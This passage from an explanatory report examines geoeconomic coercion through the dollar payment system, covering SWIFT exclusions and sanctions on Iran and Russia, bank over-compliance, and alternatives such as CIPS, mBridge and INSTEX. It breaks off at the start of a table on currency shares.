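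Russia is their main example. One set of data suggests that the American-led coalition's share of Russia's foreign financial services was about 93% before 2014 and fell to about 84% as Russia prepared for more sanctions. If so, the coalition's financial power over Russia would have roughly halved. By the formula, the lower share accounts for a fall of only about a third, and the rest comes from Russia buying fewer foreign financial services overall.

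The data are poor, though. Another series shows the coalition's share almost stable, and Russia and China both have reasons to hide their payments to each other. Clayton and colleagues call the evidence "not conclusive" in their technical paper, but in their IMF article they say without any such caveat that the coalition's power over Russia greatly diminished. Given the weak data, the technical paper's more cautious account is more reliable.

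### Why countries protect themselves too much

In the basic model, the controlling state takes the whole difference between what a bank can earn inside the network and what it can earn outside. A bank that could earn $100 million inside and $60 million outside ends up with $60 million either way. Its government therefore gains nothing from the efficiency of the American network, and tries to increase what the bank can earn outside it.

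A domestic payment system improves as more domestic banks use it, so each payment that goes through the American system makes the domestic one a little worse. The government's best policy is to subsidise its own system and ban the American one. Suppose this raises the bank's earnings to $65 million. Every other government does the same, and the controlling state has nobody left to threaten. Every other country is worse off than if no state could coerce the others, and the controlling state is no better off.

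Each government is acting sensibly, but it ignores the harm to others. When one country's banks leave the American network, the network becomes less useful to the banks that remain, and their governments have more reason to pull them out too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop", and it reverses the process by which SWIFT gained its members.

The result depends heavily on scale economies. If a payment system worked equally well however many banks used it and prices were fixed, a government could do nothing in advance to improve its banks' position outside the network. Its best policy would be to leave them alone, even though the controlling state would still take the whole gap.

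The take-it-or-leave-it offer matters just as much, because a bank that could bargain would keep some of the benefit of membership, and its government would have a reason to let it stay. Clayton and colleagues describe complete fragmentation as an extreme case, and their general model yields only a tendency toward it.

They also assume that the other countries are identical and that each can use only its own alternative. In practice, China is building a payment system for other countries to use, and the members of the euro area already share one. Countries that pool their efforts lose less scale, so a more realistic outcome might be a few blocs. A large economy can also protect itself better than a small one, which may have to choose whose network to depend on.

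The estimates suggest a cheaper defence than the basic model does. Since the first few points of diversification reduce power the most, a country can protect itself a good deal by finding a second supplier for the few inputs it can't easily replace. Clayton and colleagues recommend this, and add that most threats aren't powerful and most industries aren't strategic. If governments were that selective, the world would lose much less of the benefit of shared networks. But it is hard to know in advance which inputs to protect.

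### When restraint pays

In the basic model, a controlling state that takes everything it can ends up with nothing, so it may do better by promising to take less. Suppose a bank earns $100 million inside the network, and the state commits to demanding no more than a tenth of that. The bank keeps $90 million if it stays, compared with $65 million if its government bans it from using the American system, so its government lets it stay. The controlling state collects $10 million instead of nothing.

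Clayton and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the promised share is small enough, there are many other countries, and the hub's service is sufficiently better than the domestic ones. The other countries gain too. They still tax use of the hub somewhat, but the controlling state finds it worthwhile to cancel the tax with its own incentives.

The promise has to be credible. Once other countries have let their own systems wither, the controlling state could take the full $40 million, and countries that expect this will maintain their systems. The paper suggests that membership of international organisations can make such a promise believable, and that the recent surge in economic threats may come partly from the weakening of such commitments under Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

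Offering rewards is another way to get concessions without driving users away. Clayton and colleagues point out that a promise of aid makes staying in the network more attractive but doesn't change a country's position outside it. Countries therefore have less reason to rearrange their economies in advance than when they expect a threat.

The proof shows that some restraint is better than none, but it gives no usable figure for how much. It also concerns coercion, where the target can keep its access by complying. A state that practises denial, cutting off a rival to weaken it, offers no terms, so it can't reassure that rival by promising to demand little. It can still try to reassure everyone else by making clear that it won't cut them off next.

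### Two rival networks

This analysis assumes a single controlling state. Clayton and colleagues list competition between several such states as an open problem, and the 2026 paper leaves it open too. The cost formula still answers part of the question. Suppose a buyer spends 85% on an American input and 15% on a Chinese one, with *e* at 5. Losing the American input would raise its unit cost by 61%, while losing the Chinese one would raise it by only 4%. At an even split, losing either would raise it by 19%. A country that can use both inputs can therefore weaken one power's hold on it without giving the other a hold as strong as the first one had.

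A rival network also gives an excluded bank a better alternative than a small domestic system. Each state that controls a network can therefore demand less of its users before they leave, and has a reason to treat them well. But restraint may achieve less than it does in the model. If Stuster is right that China would want its own networks regardless, American restraint won't stop China from building them, though it might keep third countries from joining.

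The more worrying possibility is that each power will tell its users to leave the other's network. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, study one side of this with the example of the United States pressing a small European country to give up equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Each firm that gives in considers only its own costs, but its departure makes the equipment less useful to the remaining users, who then become easier to pressure.

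The country's government would take that wider damage into account and be harder to persuade, so pressure on firms works better when scale effects are strong. Pressure on governments works better when the firms Washington can hurt aren't the ones using Huawei, because it can threaten a government with harm to one industry to change what another does.

In that model, the rival supplier never responds. A real rival could make the same demand in return, and a country that had split its purchases for safety would then have to drop one supplier and depend on the other.

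## What exclusion from the dollar system did to Iran and Russia

Clayton and colleagues' model estimates how much a country loses when a hub shuts it out. It is less useful for predicting what the country's government will do next, and the governments in the two largest cases responded differently. Iran lost access to SWIFT in 2012 and accepted limits on its nuclear programme three years later. After 2018 it lost even more of its oil exports, but it rejected much broader American demands. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite threats of severe financial sanctions, and it was still fighting four years later.

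### Deterring, compelling and denying

A government may impose or threaten sanctions to deter a target from doing something it hasn't yet done, or to compel it to stop what it is doing or do something new. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought compelling was usually harder, partly because a government that gives in has to do so visibly. Both are forms of coercion, since they work by influencing the target's choices. Sanctions can also aim at denial, which means leaving the target with less money or fewer weapons, whatever it chooses to do.

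Successful deterrence leaves little evidence, because a country that doesn't invade its neighbour may never have meant to. Compellence is easier to judge if there was a clear demand and the target met it after the pressure began. Judging denial requires comparing what the target could buy under sanctions with what it could have bought without them, and what it could have bought can only be estimated.

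The aims of compelling a target and denying it resources can also conflict. A state that wants to compel must be ready to lift its sanctions when the target complies, but lifting them gives the target those resources back.

### How Iran's banks lost SWIFT

Iran had already lost most of its access to dollars by 2012. In November 2008, the Treasury stopped allowing US banks to handle Iranian payments that passed through New York between foreign banks. Under a 2010 law, foreign banks could lose their American accounts if they dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. Iranian banks could still use SWIFT to arrange payments in euros, yen and other currencies.

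Farrell and Newman trace the campaign against SWIFT to United Against Nuclear Iran, a private group led by the American diplomats Richard Holbrooke and Dennis Ross. SWIFT's annual report for 2010 showed that 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used the network. In January 2012 the group wrote to SWIFT, arguing that Iran was using the network to finance a nuclear weapons programme, terrorism and repression.

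On 2 February, the Senate Banking Committee backed the measure to allow sanctions on SWIFT itself. The measure was not yet law, but it put pressure on the Obama administration to do more.

The binding order came from the EU on 15 March 2012, when *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (Council of the EU, 2012) amended the EU's sanctions on Iran to forbid anyone from supplying "specialised financial messaging services" to the people and entities on its list. The Belgian Treasury confirmed that SWIFT had to comply. The same day, SWIFT (2012) announced that it would disconnect the listed banks at 16:00 GMT on Saturday, 17 March.

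Some 30 Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012), and Farrell and Newman count Iran's central bank among them. The ban covered only institutions on the EU's sanctions list. If Iran still had as many SWIFT users as in 2010, about a third of those users kept their connection.

### Oil revenue and the 2015 nuclear deal

Losing SWIFT made it harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil, but several other measures took effect at about the same time. A US law enacted in December 2011 exposed foreign banks to sanctions if they paid Iran's central bank for oil, with exceptions for countries that were significantly reducing their purchases. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012 and barred its insurers from covering tankers that carried it. From February 2013, another US law required the remaining buyers to keep their payments in accounts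 in their own countries, which Iran could use mainly to buy local goods.

Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The International Monetary Fund estimates that its oil and gas revenue dropped from $118 billion in the fiscal year ending in March 2012 to $63 billion in the next. The rial lost more than half its open-market value in 2012, and the economy shrank by roughly 7% in the fiscal year ending in March 2013. These figures reflect both the sanctions and Iran's own economic mismanagement, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of losing access to SWIFT.

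Iran still earned some money from oil, but through clumsier arrangements that gave it less choice about what to buy. India paid for some of the Iranian oil it bought in rupees. Iran also used money held at a Turkish bank to buy gold, and Turkey's gold exports to Iran rose from almost nothing in 2011 to about $6.5 billion in 2012.

The money stuck abroad gave the United States something to offer Iran. An interim agreement in November 2013 released $4.2 billion in instalments as Iran met its commitments. By 2015 the money still abroad came to more than $100 billion, and Treasury Secretary Jack Lew thought Iran would be able to use about half of it. In the final negotiations, Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made ending the SWIFT ban a top priority, according to Farrell and Newman.

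Under the deal of July 2015, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016. The United States and the EU then lifted their nuclear sanctions, and SWIFT could reconnect the banks.

The timing suggests that the pressure helped. In June 2013, Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani, who campaigned on getting sanctions lifted. But sanctions had done little to deny Iran the means to enrich uranium, since it roughly doubled its number of centrifuges between early 2012 and late 2013. The United States had also lowered its demands. Earlier UN resolutions required Iran to suspend all enrichment, whereas the deal allowed it to continue at a low level. The sanctions seem to have helped compel Iran to accept a compromise that fell short of the original demand.

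### Why banks refuse lawful business

In June 2014, while those negotiations were under way, the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, more than its profit for 2013. Prosecutors said that between 2004 and 2012 it had moved over $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, sometimes after removing their names from payment messages. New York's financial regulator also barred parts of the bank for a year from clearing dollars through its New York branch.

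European law allowed much of this business, but BNP had broken American primary sanctions by sending the payments through New York. In response, many other banks stopped handling even payments that American law allowed, a practice called over-compliance.

Suppose a bank would earn $5,000 on a lawful payment for medical equipment bound for Iran but spend $3,000 on checks. If a hidden link to a sanctioned company could cost it $1 billion, the bank should refuse the payment if it thinks the chance of such a link is above 1 in 500,000. It could rarely be that sure about a customer in Iran, because the Revolutionary Guards, a military branch under American sanctions, own many businesses through other companies.

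Over-compliance extends sanctions beyond what the rules require, including in ways the governments imposing them may not want. American rules exempted food and medicine, but Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that some Iranian patients still couldn't get the medicines they needed because banks refused transactions.

Banks' caution also makes sanctions relief harder to deliver, because a government can permit banks to return but usually can't make them. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to tell them that they could do lawful business with Iran. Stuart Levey, who had run the Treasury's campaign against Iran's banks and was now HSBC's chief legal officer, replied in *The Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing any new business there. Iran's oil exports recovered within about a year, but its banking ties recovered much more slowly.

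### The return of American sanctions in 2018

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions in August and November. The EU objected and revived a law that forbade European companies to obey them. Many obeyed anyway, including the French energy company Total, which abandoned a multibillion-dollar gas project in Iran. By 2019 Iran's oil exports had fallen below half a million barrels a day by most estimates, less than half the pre-deal low.

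Mike Pompeo, Trump's secretary of state, listed 12 demands, including that Iran end all enrichment, withdraw its forces from Syria and stop supporting Hezbollah. The campaign failed as compellence, because Iran made none of these changes in response. Iran kept to the deal's nuclear limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them in July 2019. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and by mid-2025 international inspectors estimated that it had more than 400 kilograms of this material.

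Exclusion worked better at denying Iran resources, at least at first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Iran's military spending fell by 15% in 2019. But Iran's forces could still afford inexpensive weapons. That September, drones and missiles that Washington traced to Iran, which denied responsibility, temporarily halted about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. Iran's oil exports later recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day, mostly through sales to small Chinese refineries.

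The United States did use the frozen money to win one narrower concession. In September 2023, Iran released five Americans as part of an exchange in which the United States let $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue move from South Korea to Qatar. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel the next month, the United States and Qatar reportedly agreed to keep Iran from spending the money.

The United States didn't need European consent to damage Iran's economy, but the lack of it may have mattered more in the bargaining. In 2015 Iran could get relief from all its main opponents by accepting one set of nuclear limits. In 2018 the United States wanted far more and had just left an agreement that Iran was observing, so Iran had little reason to expect that further concessions would bring lasting relief.

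### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 12 June, a senior American official said that Iran would get no immediate sanctions relief for signing an agreement and that any benefits would depend on verified compliance, according to IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026).

The agreement that Trump signed five days later was more generous. Iran promised to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States allowed it to sell oil immediately. Price, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, judged that the deal seemed to give Iran several benefits up front while "extracting little in return". Still, the uranium promise was the kind of concession that the 2018 sanctions had failed to get. But Iran made it after a war, and while its closure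 of the Strait of Hormuz was hurting other countries, so it is poor evidence that sanctions alone work.

The relief lasted just over two weeks. A Treasury licence of 21 June allowed trade in Iranian oil, including payment in dollars. Alpert (2026) explains in *Expert Q&A* that the licence had limited practical value because it didn't cover dealings with the Revolutionary Guards, who have a large role in the energy sector. On 6 and 7 July, Iran struck at least three commercial ships in the strait, according to RANE's *U.S. Revokes Sanctions Waivers for Iranian Oil Exports* (2026). The Treasury revoked the licence on 7 July, and OFAC's *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026) replaced it with one for winding down existing deals.

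Companies had until 17 July to finish, and payments owed to sanctioned parties now had to go into frozen accounts in the United States. The law firm Bracewell (2026) concluded that the government can withdraw such licences as quickly as it grants them. Quick withdrawal can help enforce an agreement, since the target loses the benefit as soon as it misbehaves. But few companies will sign a long contract that depends on a permission that may be withdrawn within the month, so the relief is worth less to the target from the start.

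Washington reinstated a naval blockade of Iranian ports in July and launched Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Amid US blockade, Iran central bank governor dismisses claims of economic crash*. A week before the launch, Hafezi (2026) reported in *Battered by war, Iran's rulers wary of more economic pain and unrest* that Iran's leaders feared further hardship could set off new protests. Observers believed Washington was counting on economic pressure to make Iran capitulate, according to Bezhan's *Iran Lurching Toward 'Severe Economic Collapse' As War Takes Its Toll*.

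The IMF projected that Iran's economy would shrink by 7.6% in 2026, according to IranOilGas Network's *IMF projects 7.6% contraction in Iran's economy in 2026*. The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, expected a 9% fall as crude exports dried up. Fitzgerald (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Report casts doubt on US economic pressure forcing Iranian concessions*, that the institute doubted the pressure would win strategic concessions. Bombing, the blockade and the closure of the strait all contributed to the contraction, so neither figure measures the effect of losing access to banks alone.

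The same difficulty has long affected research on sanctions. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that a well-known database counted as successes. He accepted only five, and rejected the others most often because military force had decided the outcome. If Iran makes a large concession, it will be just as hard to say how much the financial measures contributed.

By 5 December it had made none in public. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi offered to negotiate on the basis of the June agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), while the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy vowed to break the blockade. The commander also said only five or six ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month, or about 120 a day, before the war. But the new campaign was little more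 than three months old, and the interim nuclear agreement had come 20 months after Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012.

### Threats that failed to deter Russia

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States and the EU restricted long-term lending to large Russian state banks, among other measures, but left the banks connected to SWIFT. In September the European Parliament passed a resolution calling on governments to consider expulsion, and SWIFT responded with a public statement. The Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, later warned that Russia's response to an expulsion would be "without limits".

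The IMF estimated that sanctions and Russia's own countermeasures initially reduced Russian output by 1–1.5%. The halving of oil prices at about the same time did more harm. Russia didn't mount another invasion on that scale for eight years. Supporters of deterrence might partly credit the unused threat, but we have no good way to check, since nobody outside the Kremlin knows what Russia would otherwise have done.

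Russia spent some of those years preparing. It began to build its own payment messaging system and cut the dollar's share of its central bank reserves from about 46% at the start of 2018 to about 11% at the start of 2022. Because it held about a third of its reserves in euros, this gave it some protection against the United States acting alone but very little against a coalition that included Europe.

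In December 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, President Joe Biden warned Vladimir Putin of severe economic consequences. Four days before the invasion, Vice President Kamala Harris said that the purpose of the sanctions was deterrence. A month after the invasion, Biden said that "sanctions never deter". The threats should be judged by the purpose Harris gave beforehand, and they failed to achieve it.

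But Biden's claim was too sweeping. Successful threats are easy to overlook, and this one was vague about the most important penalties. The allies disagreed in public about SWIFT, and on the day of the invasion Biden said Europe didn't want to expel Russia from it. They also hadn't openly threatened to freeze most of the Russian central bank's reserves. A clearer threat might have been more likely to deter Putin, but he seems to have expected a quick victory and may have thought the sanctions wouldn't last.

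### The SWIFT ban and the frozen reserves

Soon after the invasion, in March 2022, the EU barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT. It barred three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. It did not bar Gazprombank, through which Europeans paid for gas. American sanctions also shut the main state banks out of dollar clearing. US sanctions designations rose from 743 in 2021 to more than 2,200 in 2022, according to *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting*, an article from Georgetown University's security studies review.

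The freeze on the central bank's reserves was the greater surprise. Russia held about $630 billion in reserves, partly in gold at home and partly in deposits and bonds abroad. A central bank can sell foreign bonds to support its currency only if the institutions that hold them carry out its instructions. At the end of February 2022, the allies barred their institutions from carrying out Russia's, which left it with about $300 billion in assets that it still owned but couldn't use. Most of this was in Europe, largely at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

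The rouble lost about a third of its value within days. Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate to 20%, the government limited how much money people could take out of the country, and exporters had to sell most of their foreign-currency earnings for roubles. By the summer the rouble was stronger than before the invasion.

Russia could recover because the allies kept buying its energy. Until March 2025, the US Treasury licensed energy payments, even through some sanctioned banks. High prices gave Russia a current-account surplus of about $230 billion in 2022, roughly three-quarters of the amount the allies had frozen. The comparison isn't exact, since much of the surplus went to companies rather than the central bank, but it shows how much the exemption weakened the freeze.

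In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the income on Russia's frozen assets. The EU had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months until December 2025, when it made the freeze open-ended so that one government could no longer release the money by refusing to renew. The change makes the freeze a more dependable way to keep the money from Russia, but it may also make Russia doubt that concessions would get the money back.

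### Growth, payment delays and secondary sanctions

In April 2022, the IMF expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024 before slowing to about 1% in 2025. These figures overstate how well Russians were doing, because output includes military production, even tanks that are destroyed a month after they are built. Military spending had reached about 7% of output by 2024, and the central bank raised its interest rate to 21% that October to contain inflation.

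Trade moved to countries outside the coalition. Russia's trade with China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024. *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* reports that the two countries now settle between 90% and 99% of that trade in roubles and yuan. These payments therefore no longer need an American correspondent bank.

In December 2023, President Biden signed an order threatening foreign banks with losing their accounts at American banks if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024, the Treasury extended the threat to dealings with most other sanctioned Russian people and organizations, including Sberbank. A Chinese bank that handles these transactions in yuan can therefore still lose the dollar account it needs.

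The threat soon disrupted trade. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in early 2024, and China's fell by almost 16% in the year to March. Russian importers reported that payments were taking weeks or months, and that middlemen charged several per cent to arrange them. China sold Russia about $115 billion of goods in 2024, so each percentage point added to the cost of all those payments would have come to more than $1 billion a year. But total trade between China and Russia set a record that year. Smaller banks and intermediaries had taken over much of the business, which suggests that the threat raised the cost of trade more than it reduced its volume.

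Oil became a more promising target as prices fell. In October 2025, the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and buyers demanded bigger discounts. Russia's oil and gas tax revenue fell by 24% in 2025, though lower world prices and a stronger rouble had caused much of the drop before the sanctions.

The Iran war then limited how hard Washington was willing to press Russia. On 17 April 2026, the Treasury extended a licence that eased sanctions on Russian oil, so that crude already at sea could reach its buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that withholding the oil would have raised world prices. *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* points out that the licence brought Russia revenue and gave buyers reason to expect looser enforcement whenever markets were tight. The United States still controlled dollar payments, but using that control against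 a large oil exporter had become more economically damaging.

### Judging the sanctions on Russia

Critics argue that the sanctions failed, since Russia kept fighting. Defenders reply that the sanctions made the war more expensive and left Russia with fewer weapons than it would otherwise have had. Both can be right, because the critics are judging the sanctions as compellence (making Russia stop) and the defenders are judging them as denial (limiting its means to fight).

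Growth figures are weak evidence for either view, because they don't show what Russia would have produced without sanctions. The prices and quantities of military goods are more useful. A Kyiv School of Economics study found that Russia's imports of goods important to the battlefield were only about 10% lower in most of 2023 than before the sanctions. But a study from the Bank of Finland's emerging economies institute found that prices of Chinese goods under Western export controls rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. These findings suggest that Russia got most of what it wanted but paid far more for it. The findings reflect export controls as well as financial sanctions, since a shipment may need both a willing seller and a willing bank.

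The best evidence of compellence would be if Russia changed its peace terms soon after a new sanction, without a change on the battlefield. There has been no clear case of this. But Russia does want relief. In March 2025, it said it would carry out a proposed Black Sea truce only after Rosselkhozbank, a state agricultural bank, regained access to SWIFT and other conditions were met. The EU refused to lift the ban while Russian troops remained in Ukraine. Russia evidently valued access to SWIFT much less than its aims in the war.

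### Coalitions, demands and relief

The damage depended on whether the target could still sell its main exports, so the number of countries in a coalition doesn't explain the results by itself. The United States did enormous damage to Iran in 2018 without European consent, while a much larger coalition failed to stop Russia. China, India and Turkey all kept trading with Russia, and Europe itself bought Russian gas. A coalition that includes most banks but not the target's main customers has less leverage than its share of world finance suggests.

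Allies make sanctions relief more valuable because they can offer more of it, but they also make it harder to promise. In 2015 the United States and Europe lifted their sanctions together. In the Black Sea talks, however, Washington was bargaining over network access that only the EU could restore.

Clear demands seem to help, as Drezner argues, but the target also has to be able to accept them. Pompeo's 12 points were fairly clear, but they would have required Iran to give up most of its foreign policy. The allies never told Russia exactly which steps would end which sanctions, partly because they disagreed about how the war should end. A precise offer might not have changed Putin's mind, since leaving Ukraine would have hurt him politically far more than having a few banks blocked.

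Credible relief is the condition with the strongest support in these cases. Iran made its largest concession when it could exchange specific nuclear steps for specific sums and permissions, with inspectors checking the results. That offer became harder to repeat after the United States withdrew in 2018, and harder still after the licence of June 2026 lasted 16 days. But the evidence comes from a few episodes that differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of any one condition. In 2013, for example, Iran also had a new president who wanted a deal, which careful design by the United States could not have guaranteed.

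## Alternatives to the dollar system and how far they have weakened it

Russia has lost most of its access to dollars but still trades, though at a higher cost. To use the dollar system, a bank needs a way to send payment messages, a place to clear the resulting debts, a currency both sides accept, and a recipient willing to hold that currency. A bank that replaces only one of these still depends on the dollar system for the others.

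Payment messaging is the easiest part of the dollar system to replace, and willingness to hold the currency is the hardest. After 2022 Russia sold India far more in oil than it bought in Indian goods, and it took some of the payment in rupees instead of dollars. It had little to spend them on, and by May 2023 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was complaining that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it couldn't use.

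### What each alternative replaces

Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when expulsion from SWIFT first looked possible. SPFS replaces only the messaging part of a payment. Much of its traffic is still domestic, according to *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting*, and a foreign bank has little reason to join unless it does business with Russia. Joining also became riskier in June 2024, when the EU banned its banks outside Russia from connecting. That November, the US Treasury warned other foreign banks that they could face sanctions for joining.

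China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, opened in 2015. It clears payments in yuan, so it is closer to the American network CHIPS than to SWIFT, and most instructions for yuan payments still travel over established messaging channels. According to China Daily, CIPS had 193 direct participants at the end of 2025 and 1,573 indirect ones, which reach it through a direct participant. It started with 19 and 176. CIPS can replace both American clearing and the dollar for anyone who will take yuan, but China's limits on moving money across its border make yuan less attractive to hold.

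The mBridge project is designed to settle cross-border payments without correspondent banks. Central banks issue digital versions of their currencies on a shared ledger, where a Thai bank can hand over baht and receive dirhams from a bank in the UAE in the same step. The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the UAE developed it with the Bank for International Settlements, which left in October 2024. According to China's central bank, mBridge had carried about 387 billion yuan in total by late November 2025, and about 95% of that was in digital yuan. So far, mBridge has therefore mostly been another way to pay in yuan, and CIPS usually clears more than mBridge's total in a day.

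Russia and China can trade in roubles and yuan without a new system, because a Russian bank can open a yuan account at a Chinese one. But the Russian bank then depends on Chinese banks to supply the yuan. After American threats made those banks cautious in 2024, yuan became so scarce in Moscow that the overnight interest rate on yuan loans briefly exceeded 200% a year.

Gold is useful mainly for holding wealth. No foreign government can freeze bars in a country's own vaults, but the country can't clear payments with them, so it has to find a buyer, who will usually pay in some currency.

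Dollar stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. Anyone with a digital wallet can send them without a bank, so they replace bank messaging and clearing but are still denominated in dollars. In January 2026 Elliptic, a blockchain analysis firm, linked Iran's central bank to at least $507 million of stablecoins issued by Tether. But an issuer can freeze its tokens. In March 2025 Tether froze about $28 million at Garantex, a Russian exchange under sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services.

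Governments have also begun to impose sanctions on the alternatives. The EU's 2026 measures ban transactions in Russia's digital rouble and with Russian crypto providers, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). They also cover non-financial companies that help with international payments by netting (setting debts against each other, as CHIPS does). European governments had set up their own netting company a few years earlier to get around American sanctions.

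### INSTEX

After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Britain, France and Germany wanted Iran to keep receiving the economic benefits it had promised. That September they announced a channel for payments related to Iran's exports, including oil (Erästö 2020, *European Non-Proliferation Diplomacy in the Shadow of Secondary Sanctions*). By January 2019, when they founded the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), they had narrowed the channel to food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, which were legal to trade but which banks were refusing to handle.

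The Los Angeles Times' *Europe wants to establish a trade conduit with Iran* (2019) used the pistachio trade to explain how INSTEX was designed to work. Suppose one European company sells €1 million of medical equipment to an Iranian hospital, and another buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian grower. Ordinarily the hospital would send money to Europe and the pistachio buyer would send money to Iran. With INSTEX, the pistachio buyer's euros go to the equipment seller, and the hospital pays the grower in rials through a sister company in Tehran, so no bank has to make a payment to or from Iran.

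Governments owned INSTEX, partly because the United States would be slower to sanction a company that belonged to its allies than to sanction a private bank. Seven more European countries later joined the three founders as shareholders.

Netting works only as far as trade is balanced. In the first 11 months of 2017, Europe sold Iran €851 million of medicines and bought €27 million of medicines from it, according to *INSTEX, a Game Changer?* (Aftalion, 2020). If INSTEX had netted only medicines, it could have paid European exporters about 3% of what Iranian buyers owed them. Iranian oil would have closed the gap, but Europe stopped buying it in May 2019, when Washington cancelled the last sanctions waivers. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed lending Iran $15 billion against future oil sales, but the loan needed American approval, which Europe didn't have.

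In March 2020, 14 months after its founding, INSTEX completed its only transaction, a sale of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. In 2021 the company sought a French banking licence, which would have let it process payments as well as match them, but it gave up early the next year. On 9 March 2023 its shareholders voted to close it.

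Europe and Iran blamed each other for INSTEX's failure. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the founders said that European exporters wanted to use the channel but that Iran blocked every transaction after the first for political reasons. In the Financial Tribune's *Europe’s Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*, an Iranian spokesman replied that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States. The article in Bourse & Bazaar, whose author had co-written an early proposal for such a company, also puts most of the blame on Europe. Finance ministries and central banks often resisted helping a project meant to weaken American sanctions, and governments never provided the euros needed to cover the trade gap.

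Iranian obstruction may well explain why there was no second transaction, but it is a poor explanation for the 14-month wait or the decision to leave out oil, which came from the European side. By 2020 INSTEX had little to offer Iran. An Iranian official told Aftalion, "we appreciate the political support, but it is not what we need".

### Why European firms stayed away

INSTEX removed the need for a cross-border payment, but it didn't address what large companies feared most, which was losing their business in the United States for trading with Iran. In 2017 the EU exported about €11 billion of goods to Iran and about €375 billion to the United States. A German official told Aftalion that the governments had tried to persuade banks the trade was safe, but couldn't assure them of protection from American retaliation.

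The exporters who did want INSTEX came mainly from the humanitarian sector. Their sales were already lawful under American rules, so INSTEX never tested whether companies would use a European channel for trade that Washington had forbidden. The Belfer Center's *Too Big to Evade* notes that Iran's weak rule of law also deterred companies, in addition to sanctions.

The EU tried to overcome companies' caution by law. Its blocking statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions it lists and lets them sue for damages. Erästö credits the statute, along with the threat of a World Trade Organization case, with helping to persuade the Clinton administration not to enforce an earlier law against foreign companies dealing with Iran. In 2018 the EU added the renewed Iran sanctions to the list, but the Trump administration ignored the statute. By then, the US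 Treasury had acquired much stronger powers over foreign companies. Even the European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, thought investing in Iran was too risky.

EU countries have enforced the statute rarely and unevenly, as the human rights group Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) notes. The penalties are also small. Germany's maximum fine is €500,000, whereas BNP Paribas paid the United States almost $9 billion.

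One of the few court cases concerned Telekom Deutschland, which cancelled its contracts with the Iranian bank Melli in 2018. The contracts brought in about €2,000 a month, while Telekom Deutschland's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies may not drop a customer simply to obey the listed sanctions, but it told the German courts to consider whether keeping the customer would cost the company disproportionately. Under that test, companies with more to lose in the United States have a stronger case for complying with US sanctions.

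The EU now has to decide whether to use the statute to protect an institution in a member state. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, on its sanctions list. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) says companies have six months to wind down their dealings with the court, and warns that banks, insurers and technology firms serving it could face secondary sanctions.

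*The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urged the Commission to activate the blocking statute promptly. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still gave no clear answer about the statute, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. The Commission has reason to hesitate, because the statute would order banks to take a risk that the EU still can't protect them from.

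### How much the world uses the dollar

The alternatives haven't displaced the dollar, and the main statistics disagree about whether its use is falling.

| Measure | Dollar's share | Yuan's share |
|---|---|---|
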